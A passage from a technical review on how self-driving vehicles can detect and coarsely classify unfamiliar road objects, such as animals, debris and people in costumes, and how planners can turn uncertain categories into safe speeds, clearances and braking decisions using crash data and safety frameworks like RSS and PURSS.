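Before *Beyond Known Objects*, the same group built BOUND, a detector that finds unknown objects and sorts them into broad categories at the same time (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2025, *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection*). Its training teaches it that an unlabelled region is not one of the specific known classes, but leaves open whether the region belongs to a broad category such as "animal". This is meant to keep BOUND from dismissing unlabelled objects as background. If such a region scores highly for a broad category, BOUND treats it as a possible unknown object of that kind.

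On a standard set of everyday photographs, BOUND found 21–22% of the unknown objects and assigned 15–30% of those to the right parent category, so at best it found and correctly sorted about 6% of all the unknown objects. In a second version of the test, training left out whole branches of the category tree, so a network that had seen only animals, for example, could not learn what food looks like. The share sorted correctly fell to 4–5%.

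In a larger test with about 1,200 classes, BOUND sorted unknown objects more accurately when the categories were broader. The researchers held out a random third of the classes, so most branches kept some members in the training data. BOUND chose the right parent for 79.5% of the unknown objects it found when the tree had three levels, but for only 38.1% when it had five. It found roughly 26–27% of the unknown objects in both cases. Developers who want reliable categories should therefore keep them few and broad, with varied members of each in the training data. Even with the three-level tree, BOUND found and correctly sorted only about a fifth of the unknown objects, mainly because it missed most of them.

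Zhou, Wandelburg and Beyerer (2023), in *Unknown-Aware Hierarchical Object Detection in the Context of Automated Driving*, applied the idea to driving. Their detector uses one module to locate objects and another to place them in a class hierarchy, and it learns without examples of unknown objects. They also examined how the choice of hierarchy affects detection.

Researchers could use an existing benchmark to test whether systems place unknown road objects in the right coarse category. OpenImagesRoad, by Ammar and colleagues, groups its unknown classes under broad super-classes, which could serve as the correct answers in a test that does not accept "unknown" as an answer.

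### Categories whose members do not look alike

All of these methods rely on resemblance. Wallin and colleagues say they cannot expect a correct answer when an unknown object shares no visual features with its known siblings. For this reason, they rearranged the tree for general objects. The original tree grouped objects by concept rather than appearance, so "laptop computer" and "computer keyboard" were nine steps apart.

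A driving system cannot always rearrange its tree this way, because the planner needs categories based on behaviour and harm. The category "vulnerable road user" includes people who look very different from one another on camera. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025), a review of how cameras detect such people, notes that a wheelchair's low profile can cause detection failures and that software may confuse the wheelchair with a small vehicle or a static obstacle. The "static" category is even harder to learn, because a mattress, a concrete block and a fallen sign have almost nothing in common visually. Software can learn it mainly as whatever does not look like a vehicle or a living thing.

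Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, studied the boundary between animate and inanimate using objects made to look like animals, such as cuddly toys and a butterfly-shaped rattle. The human visual cortex groups these objects with animals, while standard image-recognition networks group them with other objects. The researchers retrained one network to separate animate from inanimate without showing it any of the animal-shaped objects. The gap between animals and animal-shaped objects then grew from 1.18 to 1.62, on a scale where 1 is the average difference between two images. The gap shrank to 0.53 when they trained the network on such objects labelled "animal".

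The network groups a toy on the road correctly, since the toy is not alive. But a dancer in an inflatable dinosaur costume is a person with the surface of a toy. A network that separates animals from toys by their surface would probably put the dancer with the toys, although Duyck and colleagues did not test this. They used 99 test images and fairly old networks, and newer networks may behave differently. The experiment suggests that training on "animate" and "inanimate" labels is not enough, and that developers should add people in costumes to the training data.

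A network could score well on everyday photographs by learning to recognise fur and rounded outlines, then fail on a person carrying a large cardboard box. Boger and Firestone (2026) point out in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images* that animate and inanimate things usually also differ in features such as shape and texture. They made images that kept these features almost the same while changing the apparent animacy, and found that human vision still registered the difference.

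### What shape, motion and heat add

Other cues, such as depth, depend less on surface appearance. Rühle and colleagues got an average success rate of 65.6% over their four levels from the depth map alone, compared with 57.9% for an earlier, simpler version that used only the image. Combining depth and image raised the rate to 69.1%. A costume's colours do not affect a depth map, though the map still records the costume's outline.

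Motion helps separate things that can move from things that cannot. Dewan, Oliveira and Burgard (2017), in *Deep Semantic Classification for 3D LiDAR Data*, sorted lidar points into "non-movable", "movable" and "dynamic", which correspond closely to the "permanent", "static" and "dynamic" objects in the EU's later rules for automated parking. A neural network predicts from appearance whether a point belongs to something that could move, and a separate step estimates whether it is moving now. Combining the two over time sorted the points better than using appearance alone.

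Movement is stronger evidence than stillness because it proves that an object can move or be moved. A still object may also be able to move, so the software has to judge a sleeping dog, for example, by its appearance.

The way an object moves is more informative. Kang and Wildes (2021), in *Detecting Biological Locomotion in Video*, looked for a pattern common to animals that walk, fly or swim. The body moves forward while its parts swing back and forth unevenly, because the stroke that propels the animal differs from the return stroke. Things with wheels or propellers usually lack this pattern. The researchers' algorithm measures it in tracked objects without learning what any species looks like, and it clearly outperformed a trained alternative on their varied set of videos.

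This cue could identify a walking tapir without any pictures of tapirs. It would be less useful for a wheelchair user, a coasting skateboarder or anyone on an electric scooter, because they roll smoothly. The cue therefore fits "animate" better than "VRU", and it misses some of the people a vehicle most needs to recognise. It also takes time to observe. A full walking stride lasts about a second, during which a car at 45 mph travels 20 metres.

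For fallen objects, the more useful distinction is often between light and heavy. An empty box and a box full of metal can look identical, so Fathollahi and Kasturi (2016), in *Autonomous driving challenge*, tried to tell them apart by how they bounce. They simulated the paths of light objects that bounce and heavy ones that tend to slide, and trained a network on them. It classified 81% of new simulated paths correctly. It also did well on 40 real throws, half of a golf ball and half of a wooden cube. But these tests measured bounciness, and a bouncy object such as a lorry tyre could still kill someone. The cue also disappears once the object has come to rest.

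Heat could help where motion fails, since a sleeping dog is usually warmer than the road. Zhang and colleagues suggest thermal cameras for detecting animals and microphones for recognising unusual vehicles such as tractors, but they tested neither. Heat is an unreliable sign of life, because a recently parked car has a warm bonnet, tarmac stays hot after a sunny day, and a thick costume hides much of the wearer's warmth. It would probably work best as a reason for more caution, with its absence never taken as proof that an object is inanimate.

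### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It may be able to name an object that the vehicle's detector was not trained on, and the software could then look up the category for that name.

*COOOL* (2024) is a benchmark of 200 dashcam videos with hazards such as kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke. In the competition based on it, teams received boxes around the objects and had to identify the hazards, name them and detect when the driver reacted. Picek, Čermák and Hanzl finished second of 32 teams and describe their method in *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024). They cropped the clearest views of each object and used a vision-language model to generate the five most likely labels. On the hidden test videos, their answers contained 16.2% of the correct hazard labels.

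That figure probably understates how well the model could recognize objects. The competition compared answers with a hidden list of words, so a reasonable synonym could score nothing. Many objects were also tiny, with more than 10,000 boxes smaller than 50 by 50 pixels. More importantly for a planner, the score gives no credit for a wrong name in the right category, such as "pig" for a wild boar.

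Other wrong names put an object in the wrong coarse category. Picek and colleagues also tried using ordinary image classifiers to decide which objects were hazards, and one with 1,000 classes labelled pedestrians as "bulletproof vests". A planner that looked up the category of a vest would treat the person as inanimate. A classifier with 100 mostly broader classes correctly produced the labels "man", "woman", "girl" and "boy", but its ten most frequent labels also included "shark" and "seal". It often labelled small or poorly lit vehicles "cloud" or "tank", so the researchers set their system to treat both labels as normal traffic. This fixes errors that somebody has noticed, but it would also make the system ignore a real tank.

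A much coarser distinction worked better. When the researchers used the 100-class model only to filter out ordinary traffic and treated everything else as a possible hazard, their score for identifying hazards rose from 0.355 to 0.535. The gain did not require the classifier to name any hazard correctly. The measure differs from the one used for naming hazards, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

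Shriram, Perisetla and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection*, used the same videos but scored descriptions by similarity of meaning, which should be fairer to synonyms. They counted a description as successful if it scored above 0.80, and their system averaged 0.39. Its descriptions were good when it noticed the hazard, but it missed small ones and sometimes produced no output, which a planner must not treat as a sign that the road is clear.

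A newer study, *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026), tested ten stronger models on 1,126 difficult driving images, some with rain, snow or glare and others with odd sights such as overturned trucks. The best, Google's Gemini 3, had a mean average precision of 69.5%, higher than either of two specialised detectors. The researchers had drawn rulers along the edges of each image to help the models read off positions. Without the rulers, Gemini 3's score fell to 52.5%, and one of the specialised detectors beat every vision-language model. These models seem to be better at recognising what is in a scene than at locating it exactly, and a planner needs both kinds of information.

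The models in the comparison had to choose from 11 classes, such as car, person and traffic cone, so it did not test open naming. There was no class for animals, so a deer had no correct label. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably score higher on all of these tests. Researchers could run a more relevant test by asking a current model only whether an object is a person, another animal or neither, and counting how often it labels a person or animal as neither.

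Speed is the other obstacle. Zhou and colleagues found the models generally too slow for real-time driving and proposed using them to check the main perception system. Shriram and colleagues' method needs almost 50 queries for a ten-second clip. If a single answer took two seconds, a vehicle at 45 mph would travel 40 metres while waiting for it, nearly the whole distance that Uber's vehicle in Tempe would have needed to stop. The delay matters much less to a robotaxi that has already stopped in front of something strange and must decide whether to drive around it.

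## How should the category change the response?

A coarse category is useful only if it changes how the vehicle drives. The planner has to use the category to choose a speed, a clearance and a stopping point, while allowing for the chance that the category is wrong.

### A default response for each category

The defaults below keep harm to the object separate from harm to the vehicle's occupants. Hitting a child at 30 mph may kill the child and leave the occupants unhurt, whereas hitting a concrete block mainly endangers the occupants.

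| Coarse category | Assumed motion | Harm to the object | Harm to occupants | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible person (VRU) | Could enter the path at a run from either side | Severe or fatal | Slight | Slow early and pass wide; stop if the object is in the path or about to enter it; swerve only into space known to be clear |
| Large animal | Could bolt, freeze or turn back | Severe or fatal | Usually slight for a deer, severe for a moose | Slow early and stop in the lane; swerve only for the largest animals, into clear space |
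| Small animal | Could bolt in any direction | Usually fatal | Slight | Slow and pass wide within the lane; stop if traffic behind allows it |
| Self-moving machine | Could start or turn at any moment | Damage only | Slight to moderate | Slow and leave room for a restart; stop if it enters the path |
| Solid static object | None | Damage only | Moderate to severe | Pass wide, or stop if there is no room |
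| Light debris | Drifts with the wind | None that matters | Slight | Continue |
| Undecided | The widest range still possible | Assume severe | Assume severe | Slow and pass wide while the sensors gather more evidence |

"Animate" has three rows because the planner's response also depends on whether the object may be a person and how big it is. Lidar can often measure size without classifying the object. If the software cannot rule out a person, the top row applies.

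Most rows include slowing down because it has little downside and is easy to reverse. A vehicle that slows for what turns out to be a bag loses a few seconds, but its sensors collect more data at closer range. Slowing from 45 to 30 mph also cuts both braking distance and impact energy by more than half.

### Why swerving comes last

Most of the evidence about how these responses turn out comes from human drivers. AAA Foundation's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) estimates that debris contributed to 319,724 police-reported crashes in the United States from 2018 to 2023. The foundation read 901 police reports from Michigan to find how often certain types of crash involved debris, then applied those shares to national crash data.

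| What happened | Crashes | Injuries | Deaths | Deaths per 10,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debris fell from a vehicle or a vehicle set it in motion | 139,701 | 13,419 | 101 | 7 |
| A vehicle hit debris lying in the road | 145,436 | 11,114 | 122 | 8 |
| A driver avoided debris and then crashed | 34,586 | 8,269 | 210 | 61 |

Crashes that followed an attempt to avoid debris, usually by swerving, made up 11% of the total but caused 49% of the deaths. They were about seven times as likely to kill someone as crashes in which a vehicle hit debris lying in the road.

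However, this ratio does not measure the risk of swerving. A driver who steers around a ladder without crashing does not appear in the data, so the last row covers only failed attempts. Drivers may also be more likely to swerve for large objects or at high speed, when any crash would be worse.

The figures for animals have the same weakness. Potter (2026), in *Animals Are Involved In More Than 350,000 Crashes A Year In The US*, reports that in New Jersey, 4.5% of drivers who hit a deer were injured, compared with 27% of those who swerved and hit another vehicle or a fixed object. But the 27% excludes drivers who swerved and hit nothing. If fewer than about one swerve in six ended in such a crash, swerving would be less likely to injure the driver than hitting the deer.

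Potter also reports that crashes involving animals killed an average of 277 people a year in the United States from 2020 to 2024. This figure comes from a study whose plan, AAA Foundation's *Crashes Involving Animals* (2026), includes crashes in which a driver tried to avoid an animal. *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from IIHS, an institute funded by American insurers, counts only crashes that began with hitting an animal, and its average for the same years is about 200. If the counts differ in no other important way, more than a quarter of the 277 deaths came from crashes that did not begin with hitting an animal.

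Hitting the animal is still a serious danger. Of the 210 deaths that IIHS counted in 2024, 63% occurred in crashes where the impact with the animal was the most harmful event. The most harmful event was a rollover in 12% of the deaths, a collision with a fixed object in 8%, and a collision with another vehicle in another 8%.

The risk in a deer crash depends heavily on the vehicle. According to the Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *2025 deer fact sheet*, 17,717 deer crashes involving passenger vehicles led to two deaths and 16 serious injuries, or about one death or serious injury per thousand crashes. The 223 crashes between deer and motorcycles led to four deaths and 86 serious injuries. For people in cars, these figures support the insurer State Farm's advice to brake firmly and stay in the lane. Potter notes that advice against swerving is meant for deer-sized animals and may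 not apply to moose, elk or bison.

An ADS doesn't panic, and it can check the next lane before it moves, so far fewer than one in six of its swerves might end in a crash. That depends on how well it perceives the next lane, and Avride's vehicles moved into lanes that other vehicles already occupied. Passing wide is safer than a late swerve because the vehicle starts to move over while it still has time to abort.

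### Six test cases

A deer fits its row well, as long as the planner does not treat it as a static object when it stands still. Wisconsin DOT warns in *Stay alert on the road as deer crashes spike in late spring* (2026) that deer often change direction and freeze as they cross. The main risk is mistaking a moose for a deer, because the vehicle might then stay in its lane when it had clear space to steer into. Height is therefore a better guide than species for deciding whether to steer around the animal.

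A wheelchair user belongs in the top row. The two most likely misclassifications are as a self-moving machine and as a static object. In the first case, the vehicle still slows and leaves room for the wheelchair to move, but in the second it may pass quickly with little clearance. Treating an empty wheelchair as occupied causes only a short delay.

A horse and rider fit two rows. The planner should take the more demanding entry from each column, which means allowing for the horse's speed and tendency to bolt, the rider's vulnerability, and the danger the horse's weight poses to the vehicle's occupants. Braking hard beside the horse could startle it, so the vehicle needs to slow down well before reaching the horse. Software that gives each object only one category would lose some of this information.

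A mattress belongs with the solid static objects, even though it is soft, because it is heavy enough to catch under a car or throw a motorcyclist off. In the AAA Foundation's Michigan sample, large items such as mattresses, sofas and kayaks accounted for 18.7% of debris crashes, and vehicle parts, mostly tyres, for 28.8%. Police recorded the debris as unknown in another 20.6%, so human witnesses and investigators often fail to identify it too.

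Too much caution can cause crashes. Software that treats movement as a sign of life may brake for a plastic bag blowing across the road and cause a rear-end crash. The vehicle should continue if the bag is empty, but a bag full of rubble may look much the same to a camera. The way the bag moves in the wind is better evidence that it is light than its appearance is.

A delivery robot belongs with the self-moving machines. The vehicle should leave it room in case it starts moving again, as Serve's robot did in Waymo's account of their collision, but should not give it the same priority as a person. If the vehicle could avoid a slow collision with the robot only by braking so hard that a motorcyclist behind might crash, it should accept the collision.

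### From assumed motion to a safe speed

Before a planner can use the "assumed motion" column, developers have to put numbers in it. Set-based prediction calculates every position that an object could reach within a given time under stated assumptions, instead of forecasting a single path. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, compares three ways to decide which movements to include:

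- **All feasible movements.** The set contains everything the object could physically do. A vehicle could never pass oncoming traffic on a two-lane road, because any oncoming car could steer into its lane.
- **The most likely movements.** The vehicle can drive more freely, but it may be unable to avoid a collision if somebody does something unlikely.
- **All acceptable movements.** The set contains every feasible movement that traffic rules allow. In Koschi's example, pedestrians may walk across the road but not run.

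Koschi uses traffic rules to choose which movements are acceptable. This works less well for unknown objects, because a deer does not follow traffic rules and a small child may not know them. Developers would have to base the limits for animals and children on how they actually move, since IEEE 2846 does not supply the values.

A simplified calculation shows how much these limits matter. Suppose an object is a distance d to the side of the vehicle's path and could enter it at speed u, so that it would arrive after d/u seconds. The vehicle travels at speed v, reacts after ρ seconds and then brakes at b. To be sure of either stopping short of the object or getting its front past before the object arrives, its stopping distance must be no longer than the distance it covers in d/u seconds:

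vρ + v²/(2b) ≤ vd/u, which gives v ≤ 2b(d/u − ρ).

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the highest safe speeds are:

| Object beside the path | Assumed top speed | Safe speed with 3 metres of clearance | Safe speed with 4 metres of clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking adult | 1.5 m/s | 40 mph | 58 mph |
| Running child | 3 m/s | 13 mph | 22 mph |
| Running dog | 10 m/s | None | None |
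| Static object | 0 | No limit | No limit |

One extra metre of clearance lets the vehicle pass the child at 22 mph instead of 13 mph, so moving over can replace some of the slowing down. No speed is low enough to pass the dog safely, because it could reach the vehicle's path before the brakes came on. The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that the object sets off at top speed at the worst possible moment, but it leaves out the risk that the object will run into the side of the vehicle.

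A vehicle that applied the dog's limits to every person and animal could not pass a standing pedestrian on most streets. Either the software has to narrow the category or developers have to accept some risk that an animal will bolt.

Koschi also deals with objects that the sensors can't see. The method places imaginary road users, called phantom objects, in hidden areas from which a real one could emerge, and predicts their movements like those of any other road user. Developers could use the same idea for an animal that has gone under a stationary vehicle, by having the system keep a phantom animal there until the sensors detect the real one leaving.

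### Choosing an action that is safe in every possible world

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, expresses common-sense driving rules as mathematics. Czarnecki, in *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, lists its five rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is something others give, not something to take.
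4. Be cautious where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if doing so will not cause another.

For the first rule, RSS calculates a minimum distance from the vehicle's own reaction and braking distances, minus the distance the car in front would cover while braking. Leaving out any acceleration during the reaction time, this is

d = vρ + v²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f),

where v_f is the speed of the car in front and b_f is how hard it can brake. If both cars travel at 30 m/s (67 mph), the rear one reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², and the front one brakes at 8 m/s², the minimum is about 34 metres.

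The type of vehicle in front affects the calculation because some vehicles can brake harder than others. *Uncertainty-aware RSS* therefore proposes recognising the type and allowing for the chance that the classification is wrong.

RSS guarantees no collisions if everyone follows the rules, but it assumes perfect perception. *PURSS* ("perceptual uncertainty aware RSS"; Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) removes that assumption. Its perception system passes on a set of possible worlds that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and the vehicle may take only actions that are safe in every world in the set.

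For a measurement such as speed, the set is a range. Suppose the software measures the front car's speed as 30 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. To be 95% confident, it has to allow for any speed from 28 to 32 m/s. The lowest speed is the most dangerous for the car behind, because the front car would stop in a shorter distance. In the example above, using 28 m/s instead of 30 m/s increases the minimum gap from 34 to 41 metres.

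When an object's class is uncertain, PURSS replaces the specific label with its superclass, such as "VRU" (vulnerable road user) for an object that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, give the example of a person walking a bicycle. A classifier assigns probabilities of 0.55 to cyclist, 0.40 to pedestrian and 0.05 to car. The most probable label, cyclist, is wrong, but the smallest set of classes with a total probability of at least 95% contains both cyclist and pedestrian. If the vehicle chooses an action that is safe for both, it will be safe at least 95% of the time.

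Czarnecki points out that a perception error is irrelevant to safety if the same actions are safe in both the real and the perceived situation. This is a reason to use coarse categories.

The required confidence can also differ between decisions. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, distinguish uncertainty about whether an object exists, what state it is in (such as its speed) and what class it belongs to. Czarnecki's example of an obstructed lane treats existence much more strictly than class:

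| Question | Permitted chance of error | Required accuracy | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is something in the lane ahead? | 10⁻⁹ | Distance within 5 cm | All the time |
| Is it static, or a vehicle driving ahead? | 10⁻⁴ | Distance within 25 cm, speed within 0.5 m/s | 90% of the time |

If the software wrongly classifies the lane as clear, the vehicle may drive into something at full speed. If the software detects an object but can't identify it, the vehicle can prepare to stop, which is safe whether the object is static or a vehicle driving ahead. However, this means the vehicle will sometimes brake unnecessarily behind traffic it could have followed.

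Treating an unidentified object ahead as static is cautious because a static object requires a longer stopping distance than a moving one. For an object beside the lane, the same assumption is dangerous because it implies that the object will stay out of the way, a mistake Uber's software made in Tempe. The safe assumption therefore depends on where the object is, and PURSS allows for both possibilities.

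The PURSS guarantee holds only if classifier scores are accurate probabilities, so that a class with a score of 0.40 is correct 40% of the time, but these scores are often unreliable for unknown objects. Czarnecki wrote that developers could not assure machine learning to the levels that collision avoidance requires. They would therefore have to rely largely on other methods, such as grouping lidar points from several independent sensors, to meet the 10⁻⁹ target for detecting an obstruction.

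There may also be no action that is safe for every class in the set, as Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge. Suppose a vehicle comes over a hill and detects a large dark shape in its lane, too close to stop for. Braking in the lane is probably best if the shape is a deer, but steering onto the verge may be safer for the occupants if it is a moose. PURSS gives no way to choose between these actions, because neither is safe in both cases.

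### Comparing the expected harm

A planner can instead estimate the harm that each action would cause on average. Suppose an object lies in the road ahead, and the software gives a probability of 0.90 to soft debris, 0.07 to rigid debris and 0.03 to something animate. The costs in this example are illustrative and have arbitrary units:

| Action | Soft debris (0.90) | Rigid debris (0.07) | Animate (0.03) | Expected cost |
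|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 50 | 1,000 | 33.5 |
| Slow and pass wide | 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 1.12 |
| Brake hard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The expected loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability. For slowing and passing wide, it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.07 × 1 + 0.03 × 20 = 1.12. Hard braking has a loss of 2 whatever the object is, because it could cause a rear-end crash.

Slowing and passing wide is the best choice even though the object is probably harmless. If the probability of rigid debris stays at 7%, slowing remains best until the probability that the object is animate exceeds about 7.5%, above which hard braking is best. Continuing is best only when rigid debris and an animate object are both very unlikely. Even with rigid debris ruled out, the probability that the object is animate would have to be below about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

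Traffic behind the vehicle can matter as much as the category. If the road behind is empty and hard braking has a penalty of only 0.5, hard braking is the best response from the start. If a lorry is following closely and hard braking has a penalty of 10, slowing remains best until the probability that the hazard is animate reaches about 49%.

The two thresholds also differ in how serious an error is. If the software estimates a 3% chance that the object is animate when the true chance is 10%, the vehicle slows when it should brake hard, and the expected loss is about 0.5 higher than necessary. If the software estimates a 0.01% chance of rigid debris when the true chance is 3%, the vehicle continues at full speed, and the expected loss is about 29 higher. Developers should therefore require much stronger evidence before letting a vehicle ignore an object than before letting it slow down instead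 of stopping.

PURSS uses the same probabilities but ignores how severe each outcome would be. When the required confidence is 90%, the set contains only soft debris, so the vehicle may continue. At 95%, it also contains rigid debris, which rules out continuing. Animate objects enter the set only above 97%, although they account for 30 of the 33.5 units of expected cost from continuing.

A very high confidence level causes a different problem. At 99.99%, the set would still include animate objects even if their probability fell to 0.1%. If an animal could bolt into the vehicle's path despite the extra clearance, PURSS would not count slowing and passing wide as safe, and would require the vehicle to stop. If stopping means braking hard, it has a cost of 2, while the expected cost of slowing is only about 0.55. Salay and colleagues recognise that greater caution may delay a vehicle, but leave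 the tradeoff for future work.

The advantage of PURSS is that developers do not have to decide how many rear-end crashes are as bad as one dead pedestrian. Any such figure would be hard to defend, especially under a law like Germany's that gives human life the highest priority. An expected-harm calculation requires such a figure, because its result depends on the ratio between the two harms.

*Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) takes an intermediate approach, limiting the probability that the vehicle's safety distance is smaller than it would need to be if perception were perfect. Suppose soft debris needs no clearance, rigid debris 1 metre and an animate object 3 metres. With the probabilities above, a 5% limit would give a clearance of 1 metre, and a 1% limit 3 metres. In a simulated motorway merge, changing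 the limit made it possible to trade safety against performance. But this limit, too, applies to how often the distance is too small and doesn't account for how much harm results.

Developers could combine these approaches by requiring more confidence to rule out more serious harms, as Czarnecki does for the obstructed lane. For example, they could require 99.9% confidence that an object is not a person before the vehicle drives over it, but only 95% confidence that it will not scratch the paint. The planner could then choose the action with the lowest expected loss among those that meet these requirements.

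### When the label keeps changing

All of these methods start from the software's current estimate of an object's category, which may change several times a second. The most basic safeguard is to keep the object's past positions and measured velocity when its label changes, which Uber's software in Tempe did not do.

The planner should also adopt a more cautious category quickly and give it up slowly. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that when there is no time to tell whether something is a pedestrian or a cyclist, the vehicle may be safer assuming a pedestrian. But a cyclist can enter the vehicle's path sooner, so it would be safer to keep the more demanding entry for each property, using the cyclist's speed and the pedestrian's ability to turn in any direction, until the software can rule out one of the two categories.

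The vehicle has to end its extra caution around an object at some point, or it would keep slowing down for every bin it had once mistaken for a child. New evidence is a better reason to end it than a fixed time limit, since an object does not become safer just because the vehicle has watched it for three seconds.

Suppose the software has ruled out rigid debris in the earlier example, so that the odds are 30 to 1 in favour of a soft bag over something animate. If each new look at the object gives a result five times as likely for a bag as for an animal, the odds rise to 750 to 1 after two looks and 3,750 to 1 after three. Continuing becomes the best choice at about 1,960 to 1, so three looks are enough.

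However, the three looks must be independent. Ten camera frames taken from the same angle in one second may all contain the same misleading shadow, and Ivanovic and colleagues found that most wrong labels lasted longer than half a second. A view from much closer, a different sensor or a clear change in the object's shape would provide stronger evidence than another frame. The software should also require stronger evidence to remove "possible person" than to remove "possible vehicle", because wrongly removing the person label would do more harm.

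Some kinds of information also become certain later than others, as Czarnecki notes. A vehicle may detect an object ahead before it can measure the object's speed, and may measure the speed before it can identify the object. It can start slowing when it detects the object and speed up again if later information shows that slowing is unnecessary. If it waits until it has identified the object, hard braking may be the only option left.

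Measured motion should override a label that conflicts with it. If a "static" object moves towards the lane, the planner should forecast its path from that movement. Koschi's method similarly adjusts its assumptions when road users break traffic rules, so that the prediction still covers what they might do. Movement should change only the forecast, though. A bag blowing across the road is no more harmful to hit than one lying still.

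The planner should not override an object's label just because the object is still. If a deer freezes in the road and its measured speed falls to zero, the planner should still use the motion limits for a deer.

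## Would a different rule be safer than coarse categories?

A coarse category improves a vehicle's response only if the software usually assigns it correctly, and ProHOC put 23–33% of unfamiliar images in the wrong broad group. Each alternative rule avoids choosing a category, replaces that choice with a number, or leaves it to a person.

### Avoiding anything solid

The simplest alternative is for the vehicle to avoid any occupied space, whatever the object is, and to predict from measured motion where objects will be next. Software following this rule can avoid a mattress or a tapir in its lane without having been trained on either. The rule would probably have kept Waymo's robotaxi from hitting the utility pole in Phoenix, which the vehicle had detected.

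Developers often represent occupied space with an occupancy grid. The software divides the area around the vehicle into cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied. Suppose each lidar return from a cell quadruples the odds that it is occupied, and each beam that passes through divides those odds by four. A cell that starts at even odds reaches 64 to 1, or a 98% probability, after three returns. The planner then moves the vehicle's outline along the intended path and rejects the path if the outline would cover a cell that is probably occupied.

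For moving objects, the software also estimates a velocity for each cell. If a group of occupied cells is two metres from the lane and moving towards it at 1 m/s, the planner treats that part of the lane as occupied starting two seconds from now.

Tesla's Autopilot software director, Ashok Elluswamy, described occupancy networks in 2022 as the company's approach to "general obstacle detection", according to Teslarati. These networks estimate the probability that each point around the car is occupied, and how whatever occupies it will move. Tesmanian's *Tesla Found a Solution to General Obstacle Detection* reports that they run in about 10 milliseconds. *TriO* (Sykora, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the self-driving company Waabi that learns occupancy from camera, lidar and radar data without human labels, so its training doesn't depend on a list of named classes.

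Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, checks its main driving software with a separate collision checker. According to the company, the checker uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether a planned path is safe, and intervenes if it is not (Zoox, 2026). A Zoox job advertisement, *Senior Machine Learning Engineer*, describes the collision avoidance system's perception as a mix of "geometric, interpretable algorithms" and deep learning, so the check is not purely geometric.

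A Zoox patent from July 2024, listed by Justia, describes a check that does not require classifying an object. The software draws a contour around the object, predicts where the contour and the vehicle will be, and acts on the distance between them. The patent does not show that Zoox's vehicles work this way.

Shape can also correct a wrong label. In an example from Waymo (2021), a camera image appears to show a stop sign, but lidar helps identify it as a reflection in a shop window.

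### What geometry leaves out

A rule without categories needs an assumption about how objects might move, and has to apply the same one to everything. For example, a dog standing at the kerb and a bin beside it have the same measured speed, so to allow for sudden movement, the planner would have to assume the same top speed for both. If it assumed the speed of a running dog, it would find no safe speed for passing the bin with three or four metres of clearance. If it assumed zero, it would pass the dog as fast as the bin. Any value in between would be too cautious for bins and not cautious enough for dogs.

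Geometry also cannot show that an object is harmless. A plastic bag and a concrete block can fill the same cells.

Some hazards have no solid surface to avoid. Zoox recalled the software on 105 robotaxis in 2026 because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to NHTSA (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that one of them had driven into an active fire scene in Las Vegas. Lidar can return points from smoke, but a vehicle that avoided all those points would also stop for exhaust on a cold morning, so the software has to distinguish heavy smoke from exhaust to respond well.

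Simple clustering tends to merge neighbouring objects, but this problem is easier to solve. Wong and colleagues reduce the merging by using learned features as well as position to group lidar points. Their network learns which points belong together without having to classify the object they form.

### Treating every unknown object as a person

The worst mistake a vehicle can make with an unknown object is to drive at a person as if they were debris. Treating every unknown object as a person prevents this whenever the software has detected the person and marked them as unknown. The rule requires no further classification and has little downside at low speed. Cruise's software followed a similar rule when it braked for a possible vulnerable road user in San Francisco, and Koopman defends the same presumption for any unclassified object that a vehicle has hit.

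How much this rule would hinder a vehicle depends on how often its software labels objects "unknown". The perception system that produced the Lyft data gave most tracked objects that label, so a vehicle using it would treat most of them as pedestrians. It might stop at a crosswalk because it treats a nearby bin as a person waiting to cross. With the system used in Tokyo, the rule would rarely apply.

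A person is also not the most demanding case in every respect, since a deer is faster and hitting a moose is more dangerous to the vehicle's occupants.

The main objection is needless braking, which NHTSA has investigated in several kinds of vehicle:

| Vehicles | What NHTSA counted | Crashes | Crashes with an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y using driver assistance | About 25,900 reports | 0 | 0 |
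| Cruise robotaxis | 7,632 hard-braking events | 10 | 4 |
| Zoox vehicles | Hard-braking events, total not given | 4 | 3 |
| Daimler trucks with automatic emergency braking | 347 reports | 24 | 13 |

These figures do not give comparable crash rates. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) counts all of Cruise's hard braking, justified or not, and attributes crashes to about one in 760 events. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers reports, including one involving a death, that may relate to false braking by Daimler's trucks. About 7% of the reports involved a crash, but drivers are probably more likely to report a crash than a brief slowdown.

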